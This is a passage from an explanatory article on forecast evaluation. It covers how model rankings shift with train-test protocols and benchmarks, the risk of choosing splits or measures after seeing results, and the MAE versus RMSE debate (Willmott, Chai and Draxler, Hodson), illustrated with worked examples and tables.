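| Static: end of training moved by 1 or 3 months | 0.072 | 0.8% | 0.065 | 1.2% |

In Europe, changing the protocol reversed the order of about 40% of model pairs on average, not far from the 50% expected if the rankings were unrelated. The share of stations where the best model changed is less certain, with a 95% interval from 22.1% to 47.6%, because nearby stations give similar results.

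The paper refers to its error measure only as "loss" and doesn't specify whether it is MAE, RMSE or something else. Its results therefore can't show whether absolute or squared error gives more stable rankings.

Many of the reversals were between models of similar accuracy. The differences between models were statistically significant at only 83 of the 425 European stations. The average PSS was 0.624 at those stations and 0.844 at the rest. XGBoost ranked first under both protocols at 55.5% of stations, and the change reported for Elche, from XGBoost to persistence, occurred at only 0.9%. When Monahan and da Silva applied their own procedure to a different version of the Elche data, the top-ranked model did not change.

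They then fixed every detail of the procedure and ran it once on stations they had held back. The winner changed at 20.3% of 271 further background stations and 23.1% of 520 traffic and industrial stations. These rates are lower than in the main European sample, but well above the rates for changes within one protocol.

Adding six more models made the winner less stable. Changing the protocol now changed the winner at 60.2% of European stations and 67.4% of US monitors, although the average PSS fell to about 0.55 in both regions. Many pairs kept their order because the weakest models stayed near the bottom, but more models could rank first. Changes within one protocol also changed the European winner more often than before, at 27.2% of stations for the static split and 22.8% for rolling origins.

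The cause of the gap between protocols is less clear. At the median European station, the static models' training data ended 637 days before the test period. But when Monahan and da Silva extended the training data up to the start of the test period, the PSS fell only from 0.801 to 0.773. Since 21 months of newer training data made so little difference, monthly refits probably don't explain most of the gap.

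The observations available at each origin might matter more. Persistence needs no fitting, so it should make identical forecasts under both protocols if it always copies the latest value. If it copied an older value under the static split, it would do much worse there. The models were much easier to tell apart under that split. A statistical procedure that keeps every model it can't rule out as the best kept all three in 9.1% of cases, compared with 65.3% under rolling origins. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't establish it.

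### The same protocol on different days

An earlier version of the 15-day check in Europe moved the rolling protocol's calendar without keeping the scored forecasts the same. The PSS was 0.721, almost as high as for a change of protocol, compared with 0.230 when the targets were identical. In a similar check with nine models, the winner changed at 85.9% of stations when only 0.5% of the scored forecasts coincided, and at 22.8% when the targets were identical.

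Monahan and da Silva treat the earlier check as a design error because it changed both the refit dates and the test sample. For someone choosing a model, though, its result may be the more worrying one. Two years of monthly origins give only about 24 forecasts per horizon. With independent, normally distributed errors, the standard error of MAE would be about 15% of its value. Closely matched models can easily swap ranks when tested on a different set of 24 days, even under the same protocol.

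### Leaders that change from week to week

A live benchmark repeatedly scores models on new data. In *LiveHouse-TS*, Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collect public data such as river flows, market prices and web traffic, and require each model to forecast before the outcome exists, so a foundation model cannot have seen the answers in training.

The weekly rankings use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a whole predicted distribution with the outcome. For a model that predicts one number with certainty, CRPS equals the absolute error. From week 27 to week 30 of 2026, the lead alternated among Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS. Stopping the benchmark after any one of those weeks would have produced a single winner.

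For point forecasts, Wen and colleagues calculate RMSE after rescaling each series to a common spread. Their June 2026 results, on the ten datasets with complete data, differ sharply between the two measures. The table gives the average ranks of five of the 12 models.

| Model | Average RMSE rank | Average CRPS rank |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-2.5 | 3.30 | 9.20 |
| Chronos-2 | 3.80 | 7.25 |
| TiRex | 4.00 | 7.05 |
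| Moirai-2.0 | 4.70 | 2.30 |
| Toto-1.0 | 10.70 | 2.95 |

The first three models ranked poorly on CRPS in June, but each ranked first on it at some point in the following weeks. Such a fast recovery is hard to explain by new data alone. When a model supplies only a single number, the benchmark scores it as a forecast with all its probability on that number, which can give even a good point forecast a poor CRPS. If this hurt some of these models' ranks in June, part of their later improvement came from the scoring.

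The weekly changes in ranking show that one week is too short to identify the best model. They don't show that the models' underlying accuracy changed, because models of similar accuracy would swap places from week to week by chance.

### Predicting the ranking on the next forecast

Tests on past data are more informative about a model's average performance than about its next forecast. Choudhry, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *A Verifier from the Past* while trying to improve foundation models without retraining them. They gave a model several versions of the same history, such as the full series, only its latest half, or the changes between successive values. They tested each version at rolling origins in the past, kept up to three that beat the unaltered history, and averaged their forecasts with the forecast from the unaltered history.

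They scored the past tests by the MAE of the median forecast and reported final point accuracy as MASE. For Chronos-2 on the GIFT-Eval benchmark, they compared the versions' rankings in past tests with their rankings on the actual test data. The median Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.63 for a configuration (a set of forecast windows from one dataset with the same horizon), but only 0.25 for a single forecast window.

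Noise alone could produce a gap of this size. If each version has a fixed advantage or disadvantage, and every window adds independent noise with three times the variance of those fixed differences, the correlation between two windows is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. Averaging five windows on each side divides the noise variance by five and raises the correlation to 1/(1 + 3/5) = 0.625. The low correlation between single windows therefore doesn't prove that each window has its own best version.

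These correlations compare inputs to one model. Rankings of rival models might be more stable if the models differ more in accuracy. The past tests were still useful, since choosing versions by their past scores lowered Chronos-2's MASE by about 1%, while choosing them at random from the same pool raised it by 4.8%.

### Choosing the split after seeing the results

A researcher who tries several splits and reports the most favourable one can make a useless model look good. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, calculate how often this happens. They use MSE to compare a simple model with a larger one whose extra predictors have no real value, and re-estimate both models' parameters on an expanding window.

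With a split fixed in advance, a test at the 5% level wrongly favours the larger model 5% of the time. If the researcher tries every split between 10% and 90% of the data, at least one gives a false positive 15% of the time when the larger model has one extra predictor, and nearly 22% of the time when it has five. These rates are close to the 14% and 23% expected from three and five independent tests. They are no higher, even with hundreds of splits, because the test periods overlap heavily.

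The risk of a false positive is greatest with short test periods. Searching only the splits that use 80% to 90% of the data for training still raises the false positive rate above 10%. A long test period also gives the best chance of detecting a real improvement, so for this kind of test Hansen and Timmermann's results favour a 70/30 split over an 80/20 one.

They also calculate how strong the best result must be to make up for having tried many splits. With one extra predictor, the smallest p-value across all the splits must be below 1.3% to be significant at the 5% level.

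They applied this to monthly US stock returns from 1926 to 2010. One model predicted returns from the gap in yield between riskier and safer corporate bonds, and the benchmark used the average past return. The model looked useful if the test period began between the early 1950s and the early 1970s, but not if it began earlier or later. Its smallest p-value was 3.4%, which isn't significant even at the 10% level after the correction. A model based on the dividend yield remained significant after the correction, with a smallest p-value below 0.1%. Researchers can therefore try many splits, provided they report them all or correct for the search.

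Diebold (2012) argues in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* that the Diebold–Mariano test was meant for comparing forecasts, and that researchers who want to compare models have simpler and more convincing methods that use the full sample. These methods avoid the choice of split, but a forecaster who wants to know how a system would have performed in use still needs forecasts made without knowledge of the outcomes.

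### When one quarter decides the winner

Results from even a long test period can depend on one extreme event. *New York FED Staff Nowcasts and Reality* (Siliverstovs, 2021) evaluates a Federal Reserve Bank of New York model that predicts US economic growth for the current or next quarter from many economic indicators. The paper compares the model's MSE with that of a forecast equal to average past growth.

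The table shows how much higher or lower the Fed model's MSE was than the simple forecast's for each set of test quarters. The columns give the time before the first official growth estimate.

| Quarters in the test | 20 weeks before | 10 weeks before | Same week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 quarters of expansion | +71.8% | +28.0% | −2.2% |
| Plus 7 quarters of recession, 2007–2009 | +16.5% | −30.8% | −54.6% |
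| Plus the first 2 quarters of 2020 | −5.4% | −81.8% | −68.6% |

In forecasts made twenty weeks ahead, the simple forecast had a lower MSE than the Fed model until the last of the 74 quarters, the second quarter of 2020. The US economy shrank at an annual rate of 31.7% that quarter, and the Fed model's error was so much smaller that it ended up with the lower MSE over the whole period. *Assessing Nowcast Accuracy of US GDP Growth in Real Time* (2019) found a similar pattern for another complex model: most of the evidence in its favour came from a few quarters of recession.

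The crisis quarters still belong in the evaluation, because a central bank may value accuracy in a recession far more than in ordinary times. But someone choosing a model for ordinary times would get the wrong answer from the overall MSE, so the two kinds of period need separate results.

A plot of the cumulative difference in squared errors exposes such cases. Siliverstovs credits the method to Welch and Goyal (2008). If $e_{1,s}$ and $e_{2,s}$ are the two models' errors at time $s$, the plot shows

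$$C_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t}\left(e_{1,s}^2 - e_{2,s}^2\right).$$

A steady rise in the cumulative difference in squared error means the first model is consistently worse, and a steady fall means it is consistently better. A flat line means neither has an advantage. A change of direction shows that the better model has changed, and a sudden jump shows that one observation has had a large effect. Dividing the last point by the number of forecasts gives the difference in MSE.

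The earlier ten-day example shows what such a jump looks like. Model A misses by 2 every day, and Model B misses by 1 on nine days and by 9 on the last. Taking Model B as the first model, the running totals are:

| Up to day | 1 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in squared errors | −3 | −15 | −27 | +50 |
| Difference in absolute errors | −1 | −5 | −9 | −2 |

Model B leads on both measures for nine days. On the tenth day, it falls behind on squared error but keeps a smaller lead on absolute error. Plotting both measures over the ten days shows which day made MAE and MSE disagree.

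The plot also helps with choosing a test period. The change in the line between any two dates gives the result for that period, so a reader can check many starting dates on one graph. This works exactly for rolling-origin forecasts with an expanding window and a refit at every origin, because each forecast uses all the earlier data wherever the test begins. With a static split, moving the start of the test also changes the training data, so the researcher has to refit the models and draw a new line.

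## The argument over reporting one measure or both

Researchers can choose an error measure, like a train-test split, after seeing the results. Reporting both MAE and RMSE makes this harder to hide, but some researchers argue that one well-chosen measure is better.

### What forecasters report

Gneiting counted the error measures used in the 2008 volumes of twelve journals in forecasting, statistics, econometrics and meteorology. Of the 208 papers that summarised forecast accuracy with an average error, 177 (85%) used squared error and 51 (25%) used absolute error. The table shows the five journals with the most such papers.

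| Journal | Forecasting papers | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Journal of Forecasting | 32 | 21 | 10 | 8 |
| Journal of Forecasting | 25 | 23 | 13 | 5 |
| Monthly Weather Review | 63 | 58 | 8 | 2 |
| Weather and Forecasting | 26 | 20 | 11 | 0 |
| Quarterly Journal of the Royal Meteorological Society | 19 | 19 | 0 | 0 |

Some papers appear in more than one column. In the Journal of Forecasting, at least 11 of the 25 papers must have used both squared and absolute errors, because the two counts, 23 and 13, add up to 36. In the International Journal of Forecasting, the two counts add up to only 31, so possibly none of its 32 papers used both.

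Businesses have different habits. Gneiting also collected four surveys of the measures that organisations use:

| Survey published | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 27% | 19% | 9% |
| 1995 | 10% | 25% | 52% |
| 2006 | 6% | 20% | 45% |
| 2007 | 9% | 36% | 44% |

Botchkarev (2018), in *Performance Metrics (Error Measures) in Machine Learning Regression, Forecasting and Prognostics*, gives different figures for the 1982 survey (34%, 18% and 15%), though squared error still comes first. Botchkarev also warns that the surveys had different kinds of respondents and that only some allowed several answers, so they show a rough trend at best.

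In *An Overview of Performance Measurement for Demand Forecasting*, Robus, Kőműves and Walter reviewed 193 papers from 2013 to 2022 that used neural networks to forecast demand. They counted 92 uses of MAPE, 80 of RMSE, about 51 of MSE and about 46 of MAE, but only four of MASE. The papers used an average of 1.78 measures each, and the most common combination was MAPE, RMSE and MAE.

In recent machine-learning papers, the choice of measures often depends on the benchmark. *MSAR* (2026), which introduces a forecasting model, reports MAE, MAPE and RMSE on short-term benchmarks but MSE and MAE on long-term ones, and cites standard practice as a reason. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, trace the long-term convention to Informer, a forecasting model whose developers used MSE and MAE at a few fixed horizons. Later researchers copied the format.

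Other recent work uses different combinations. Wen and colleagues define MSE, RMSE and MAPE as the point measures for LiveHouse-TS, and *The Nixtlaverse* (2026), a description of a collection of open-source forecasting tools, reports MASE and RMSE. *Exploring the past and forecasting the future of malaria*, a study of Nigerian states, uses MAE, MSE and RMSE, although MSE and RMSE always rank models the same way on any single test set.

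### Willmott and Matsuura against Chai and Draxler

Willmott and Matsuura argued in 2005 that researchers should compare average model error by MAE alone. They used sets of four made-up errors, each set with an MAE of 2. RMSE is also 2 when every forecast misses by 2, but it rises to 4 when three forecasts are perfect and the fourth misses by 8. RMSE therefore mixes the average size of the misses with their spread, and a reader who sees only the RMSE can't separate the two.

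Willmott and Matsuura went further in a 2017 article with Robeson in *Eos*, an Earth-science magazine. They urged scientists to stop reporting RMSE as a measure of average error and to publish MAE, the sample size and plots of the errors instead. They worried, among other things, that policymakers who read RMSE as a climate model's average error would think the model less accurate than it is.

Critics of RMSE are right that it isn't the average miss, but that doesn't show that the average miss is what a user needs to know. Over four forecasts, missing by 2 every time gives the same MAE as missing once by 8, but the consequences can be very different.

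Chai and Draxler (2014), in *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)?*, replied that the example works equally well in reverse. Four misses of 4 have the same RMSE as one miss of 8 and three perfect forecasts, but their MAE is 4 instead of 2, so each measure loses information that the other keeps.

Chai and Draxler's main argument for RMSE is that when errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero, RMSE estimates their standard deviation, which is enough to describe the whole distribution. They drew random errors from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, five times for each sample size. RMSE ranged from 1.00 to 1.05 with 100 errors and from 0.65 to 1.48 with four. They recommend printing all the errors when there are so few.

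This simulation favours RMSE less than they suggest. With 100 errors, MAE was between 0.78 and 0.82, also close to its true value of 0.80. If the errors are known to be normal, multiplying MAE by 1.253 estimates the standard deviation only slightly less precisely than RMSE does.

Real errors may not be normal either. Chai and Draxler mention an earlier comparison of modelled and satellite-measured nitrogen dioxide, in which the ratio of RMSE to MAE ranged from 1.63 to 2.29. For normal errors with a constant spread, the ratio can't exceed 1.253 in a large sample, even if the model is biased.

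Their argument about large errors is stronger. RMSE gives more weight to unfavourable conditions, so it can reveal a difference between models that many ordinary errors would obscure in MAE. But they also say it may be justifiable to discard outliers that are orders of magnitude larger than the other errors. In a published exchange with referees, Hodson objects that they concede the problem by saying this, and asks why they would delete data instead of using a measure less sensitive to outliers.

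Chai and Draxler also correct a mathematical objection to RMSE. A distance should satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that going directly from one point to another is never longer than going through a third. Willmott and colleagues had argued that measures based on squares violate this inequality, using distances of 4, 2 and 3. The direct route of 4 is shorter than 2 + 3, but its square, 16, is more than 4 + 9. Chai and Draxler point out that this rules out MSE as a distance but not RMSE, because taking the root restores the inequality.

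Chai and Draxler recommend a combination of measures that includes both MAE and RMSE, because any single number shows only one aspect of the errors. Their paper has a reputation as a defence of RMSE, but they don't claim that RMSE is the better measure.

### Hodson's likelihood argument

Hodson thinks that both sides missed the theory that justifies each measure. Hodson starts from the likelihood, the probability (or probability density) that a model gives to the observed data. Without a prior reason to favour one model, a researcher should prefer the one with the highest likelihood.

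Suppose first that the errors are independent and normal, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Independence means that the densities of the individual errors multiply:

$$L = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-e_t^2/(2\sigma^2)}.$$

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum without changing which model comes first:

$$\log L = -n\log\sigma - \frac{n}{2}\log(2\pi) - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{t=1}^{n} e_t^2.$$

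For a given $\sigma$, only the last term depends on the forecasts. The model with the smallest sum of squared errors, and so the lowest MSE, has the highest likelihood.

If the errors are instead independent and follow a Laplace distribution with scale $b$, the same steps give

$$\log L = -n\log(2b) - \frac{1}{b}\sum_{t=1}^{n} |e_t|,$$

and the model with the lowest MAE has the highest likelihood.

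The ten-day example shows how this works when MAE and RMSE disagree. Model A misses by 2 every day, while Model B misses by 1 on nine days and by 9 on the other. The values of $\sigma$ and $b$ that fit each model's errors best are its own RMSE and MAE. Substituting them gives these log-likelihoods, where higher is better:

| | Assuming normal errors | Assuming Laplace errors |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | −21.1 | −23.9 |
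| Model B | −25.2 | −22.8 |

The first column ranks the models as RMSE does, and the second as MAE does. Unlike RMSE and MAE, however, likelihoods are also comparable across columns. Model A with normal errors has the highest value, about five times the likelihood of Model B with Laplace errors. (The difference in logarithms is 1.7, and $e^{1.7}$ is about 5.)

A short calculation shows which distribution suits a model's errors better. With the best-fitting scales, the Laplace likelihood is higher whenever

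$$\frac{\text{RMSE}}{\text{MAE}} > \sqrt{\frac{2e}{\pi}} \approx 1.32,$$

where $e$ is the constant 2.718. Model A's ratio is 1 and Model B's is 1.67, so the two models' errors point to different measures. Hodson says that comparing models with different error distributions requires formal likelihoods.

Hodson therefore objects to routinely reporting both measures. They aren't independent, and a table with both leaves readers to decide how much weight to give each. If the evidence strongly favours one error distribution, Hodson considers the other measure unnecessary and potentially confusing. If the evidence for each distribution is similar, researchers can present both measures with weights based on their likelihoods. Hodson accepts extra measures for specific tasks, such as a separate check on total river flow in hydrology.

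One referee replied that strong evidence for one measure is hard to obtain in most applications, and that reporting several measures is a practical way to guard against mistaken conclusions. Hodson answered that the evidence is the ratio of the two likelihoods, which is easy to calculate. Hodson is right that the ratio is easy to calculate, as the example shows, but ten errors are too few to establish their distribution.

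Another referee raised a more serious problem for time series. Forecast errors often depend on one another, as in the earlier example of a factory closure, but multiplying their densities treats them as independent. Hodson replied that likelihood methods can allow for this dependence, but considered the topic too advanced for a short paper. When the likelihood does allow for it, the model with the lowest MSE or MAE may not have the highest likelihood.

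When errors are neither normal nor Laplace, Hodson suggests improving the model, transforming the data, using a more robust measure or building a suitable likelihood. For a river that sometimes runs dry, one part of the likelihood can describe the chance of zero flow and another the size of positive flows. A retailer could model days without sales the same way.

### Choosing by the cost of errors

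The most likely model isn't necessarily the most useful. In the decision theory Gneiting sets out, a loss function gives the monetary or social loss from each action under each possible outcome, and the user chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. The right measure then depends on who uses the forecast.

Suppose that three businesses can buy the same ten forecasts from Model A or Model B, but pay for errors in different ways.

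| Cost of a miss | Model A, total | Model B, total |
|---|---|---|
| $10 for every unit | $200 | $180 |
| $10 for the first unit, $20 for the second, $30 for the third, and so on | $300 | $540 |
| $50 for any miss of more than one unit | $500 | $50 |

Two businesses with the same forecasts and outcomes can be right to choose different models. One might be a shop that can always obtain or dispose of another unit at the same price. Its cost grows in proportion to the miss, so it should choose Model B, which has the lower MAE. The other might be an electricity supplier that has to use increasingly expensive power stations as the miss grows. A miss of 9 costs it $450, 45 times as much as a miss of 1, so it should choose Model A, which has the lower RMSE.

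For whole-number misses, the supplier's average cost per forecast is $5 × (MAE + MSE), which gives $30 for Model A and $54 for Model B. The cost therefore isn't exactly proportional to the squared error, and a user with such costs needs both measures, combined according to the prices.

A customer of the third business might charge a fixed penalty whenever a delivery is off by more than one unit. MAE ranks the correct model first, but by only 10%, while the actual costs differ tenfold. The business would do better to calculate its costs directly.

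Cost and likelihood can still both guide the choice of measure. If both models' errors are normal with mean zero, MAE and RMSE rank them the same way in the long run. The shop could then use RMSE to find the model with the lower MAE, which might be slightly more reliable because RMSE is less noisy for such errors. A user who has asked for a particular quantity, such as the mean, also needs a measure that is consistent for it.

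Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto argue that researchers should evaluate both how close forecasts are to the outcomes and how well they support decisions. They note that traders follow trends using moving averages, which are not designed to minimise forecast errors, and judge the resulting strategies by return and risk. Reporting a second measure of average error would not address this criticism.

### The case for reporting both

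A benchmark's developers rarely know what errors will cost each reader. Publishing both MAE and RMSE lets a shop and an electricity supplier each use the measure that better suits its needs.

Islam and Mohammed report both MASE and RMSSE because they treat agreement between the two as evidence for a ranking and disagreement as a warning. Agreement does show that the ranking doesn't depend on squaring the errors, but it is much weaker evidence that one model is truly better.

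Suppose that two models are equally accurate and have normal errors that are independent from day to day. One will have the lower MAE in any test by luck, and usually the same luck will give it the lower RMSE. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the differences in MAE and in MSE, the chance that both favour the same model in a large test set is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}.$$

If two models are equally accurate, the correlation between their difference in MAE and their difference in MSE is 0.94 when their errors are unrelated, and falls towards 0.80 when their errors are nearly identical. The two measures therefore favour the same model between 79% and 89% of the time, even though neither model is better. A researcher still needs a significance test when both measures agree.

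Cerqueira (2025) says in *ModelRadar* that most measures agree on the best model if the sample is large enough. A large sample can remove disagreements that come from noise, but not lasting ones like that in the ten-day example.

Disagreement between measures is often more informative than agreement because it gives the researcher a reason to look at the individual errors. *Quantum-classical hybrid models based on error correction for time series forecasting* (2026) does this for a sunspot series on which MSE, MAE and MAPE disagreed. It plots the forecasts against the observed values, then the original errors, followed by their squares, absolute values and percentages. Squaring makes the large errors stand out and shrinks those near zero, so a reader can see which time points contribute most to each average.

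For this to work, the two measures should differ in only one respect. MAE and RMSE differ only in squaring, as do MASE and RMSSE. *The Nixtlaverse* combines MASE and RMSE, which are harder to interpret together because only MASE adjusts for the size of each series. A second measure can also expose a calculation mistake. Islam and Mohammed's first analysis used a wrong denominator that inflated one RMSSE, but this mistake would not have affected a correctly calculated MASE.

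### The case against

MAE and MSE are calculated from the same forecast errors, so winning on both can look like more evidence than it is. But the two measures are not interchangeable. In *QuitoBench*, a model had the same rank on both in only 48.0% of individual instances.

A more serious objection is that researchers can calculate both and then emphasise whichever favours their model. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto print an illustrative table of results for three recent methods, without naming them. On one dataset of readings from electricity transformers, two of the methods could each claim first place:

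| Steps ahead | Method A, MSE | Method B, MSE | Method A, MAE | Method B, MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.354 | 0.349 |
| 192 | 0.352 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.372 |
| 336 | 0.381 | 0.392 | 0.401 | 0.395 |
| 720 | 0.439 | 0.466 | 0.439 | 0.431 |

At all four horizons, Method A has the lower MSE and Method B has the lower MAE. This consistent split could occur if the developers trained Method A on squared error and Method B on absolute error, a mismatch that Hewamalage and colleagues criticise in other papers. The table doesn't give the training losses, so this is only a possibility.

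When the difference between two models is pure chance, reporting whichever of MAE and RMSE favours the new model raises the risk of a false positive only slightly. For the two equally accurate models above, a test at the 5% level would wrongly find the new model better on at least one measure about 6.5% to 7.5% of the time. Trying every train-test split can raise the rate to 15% or more. The choice of measure matters more when the models' error distributions differ in shape, because it can then decide which model wins however much data there is. Researchers who also choose among many datasets and horizons have more chances to find a favourable result.

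This is a reason to name the main measure in advance, but researchers can still report both. If Method A's developers had published only MSE, readers would not have learned that Method B had the lower MAE.

*Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (2026) shows how researchers can make such a commitment checkable. The researchers registered their plan before the evaluation and saved every prediction. A separate AI agent then received the code, the plan and digital fingerprints for checking the files. It used its own code to recalculate the main results from the saved forecasts, and matched the MAE tables to about 14 decimal places. Anyone with those forecasts and the outcomes could also calculate RMSE, or what the errors would cost their own business.
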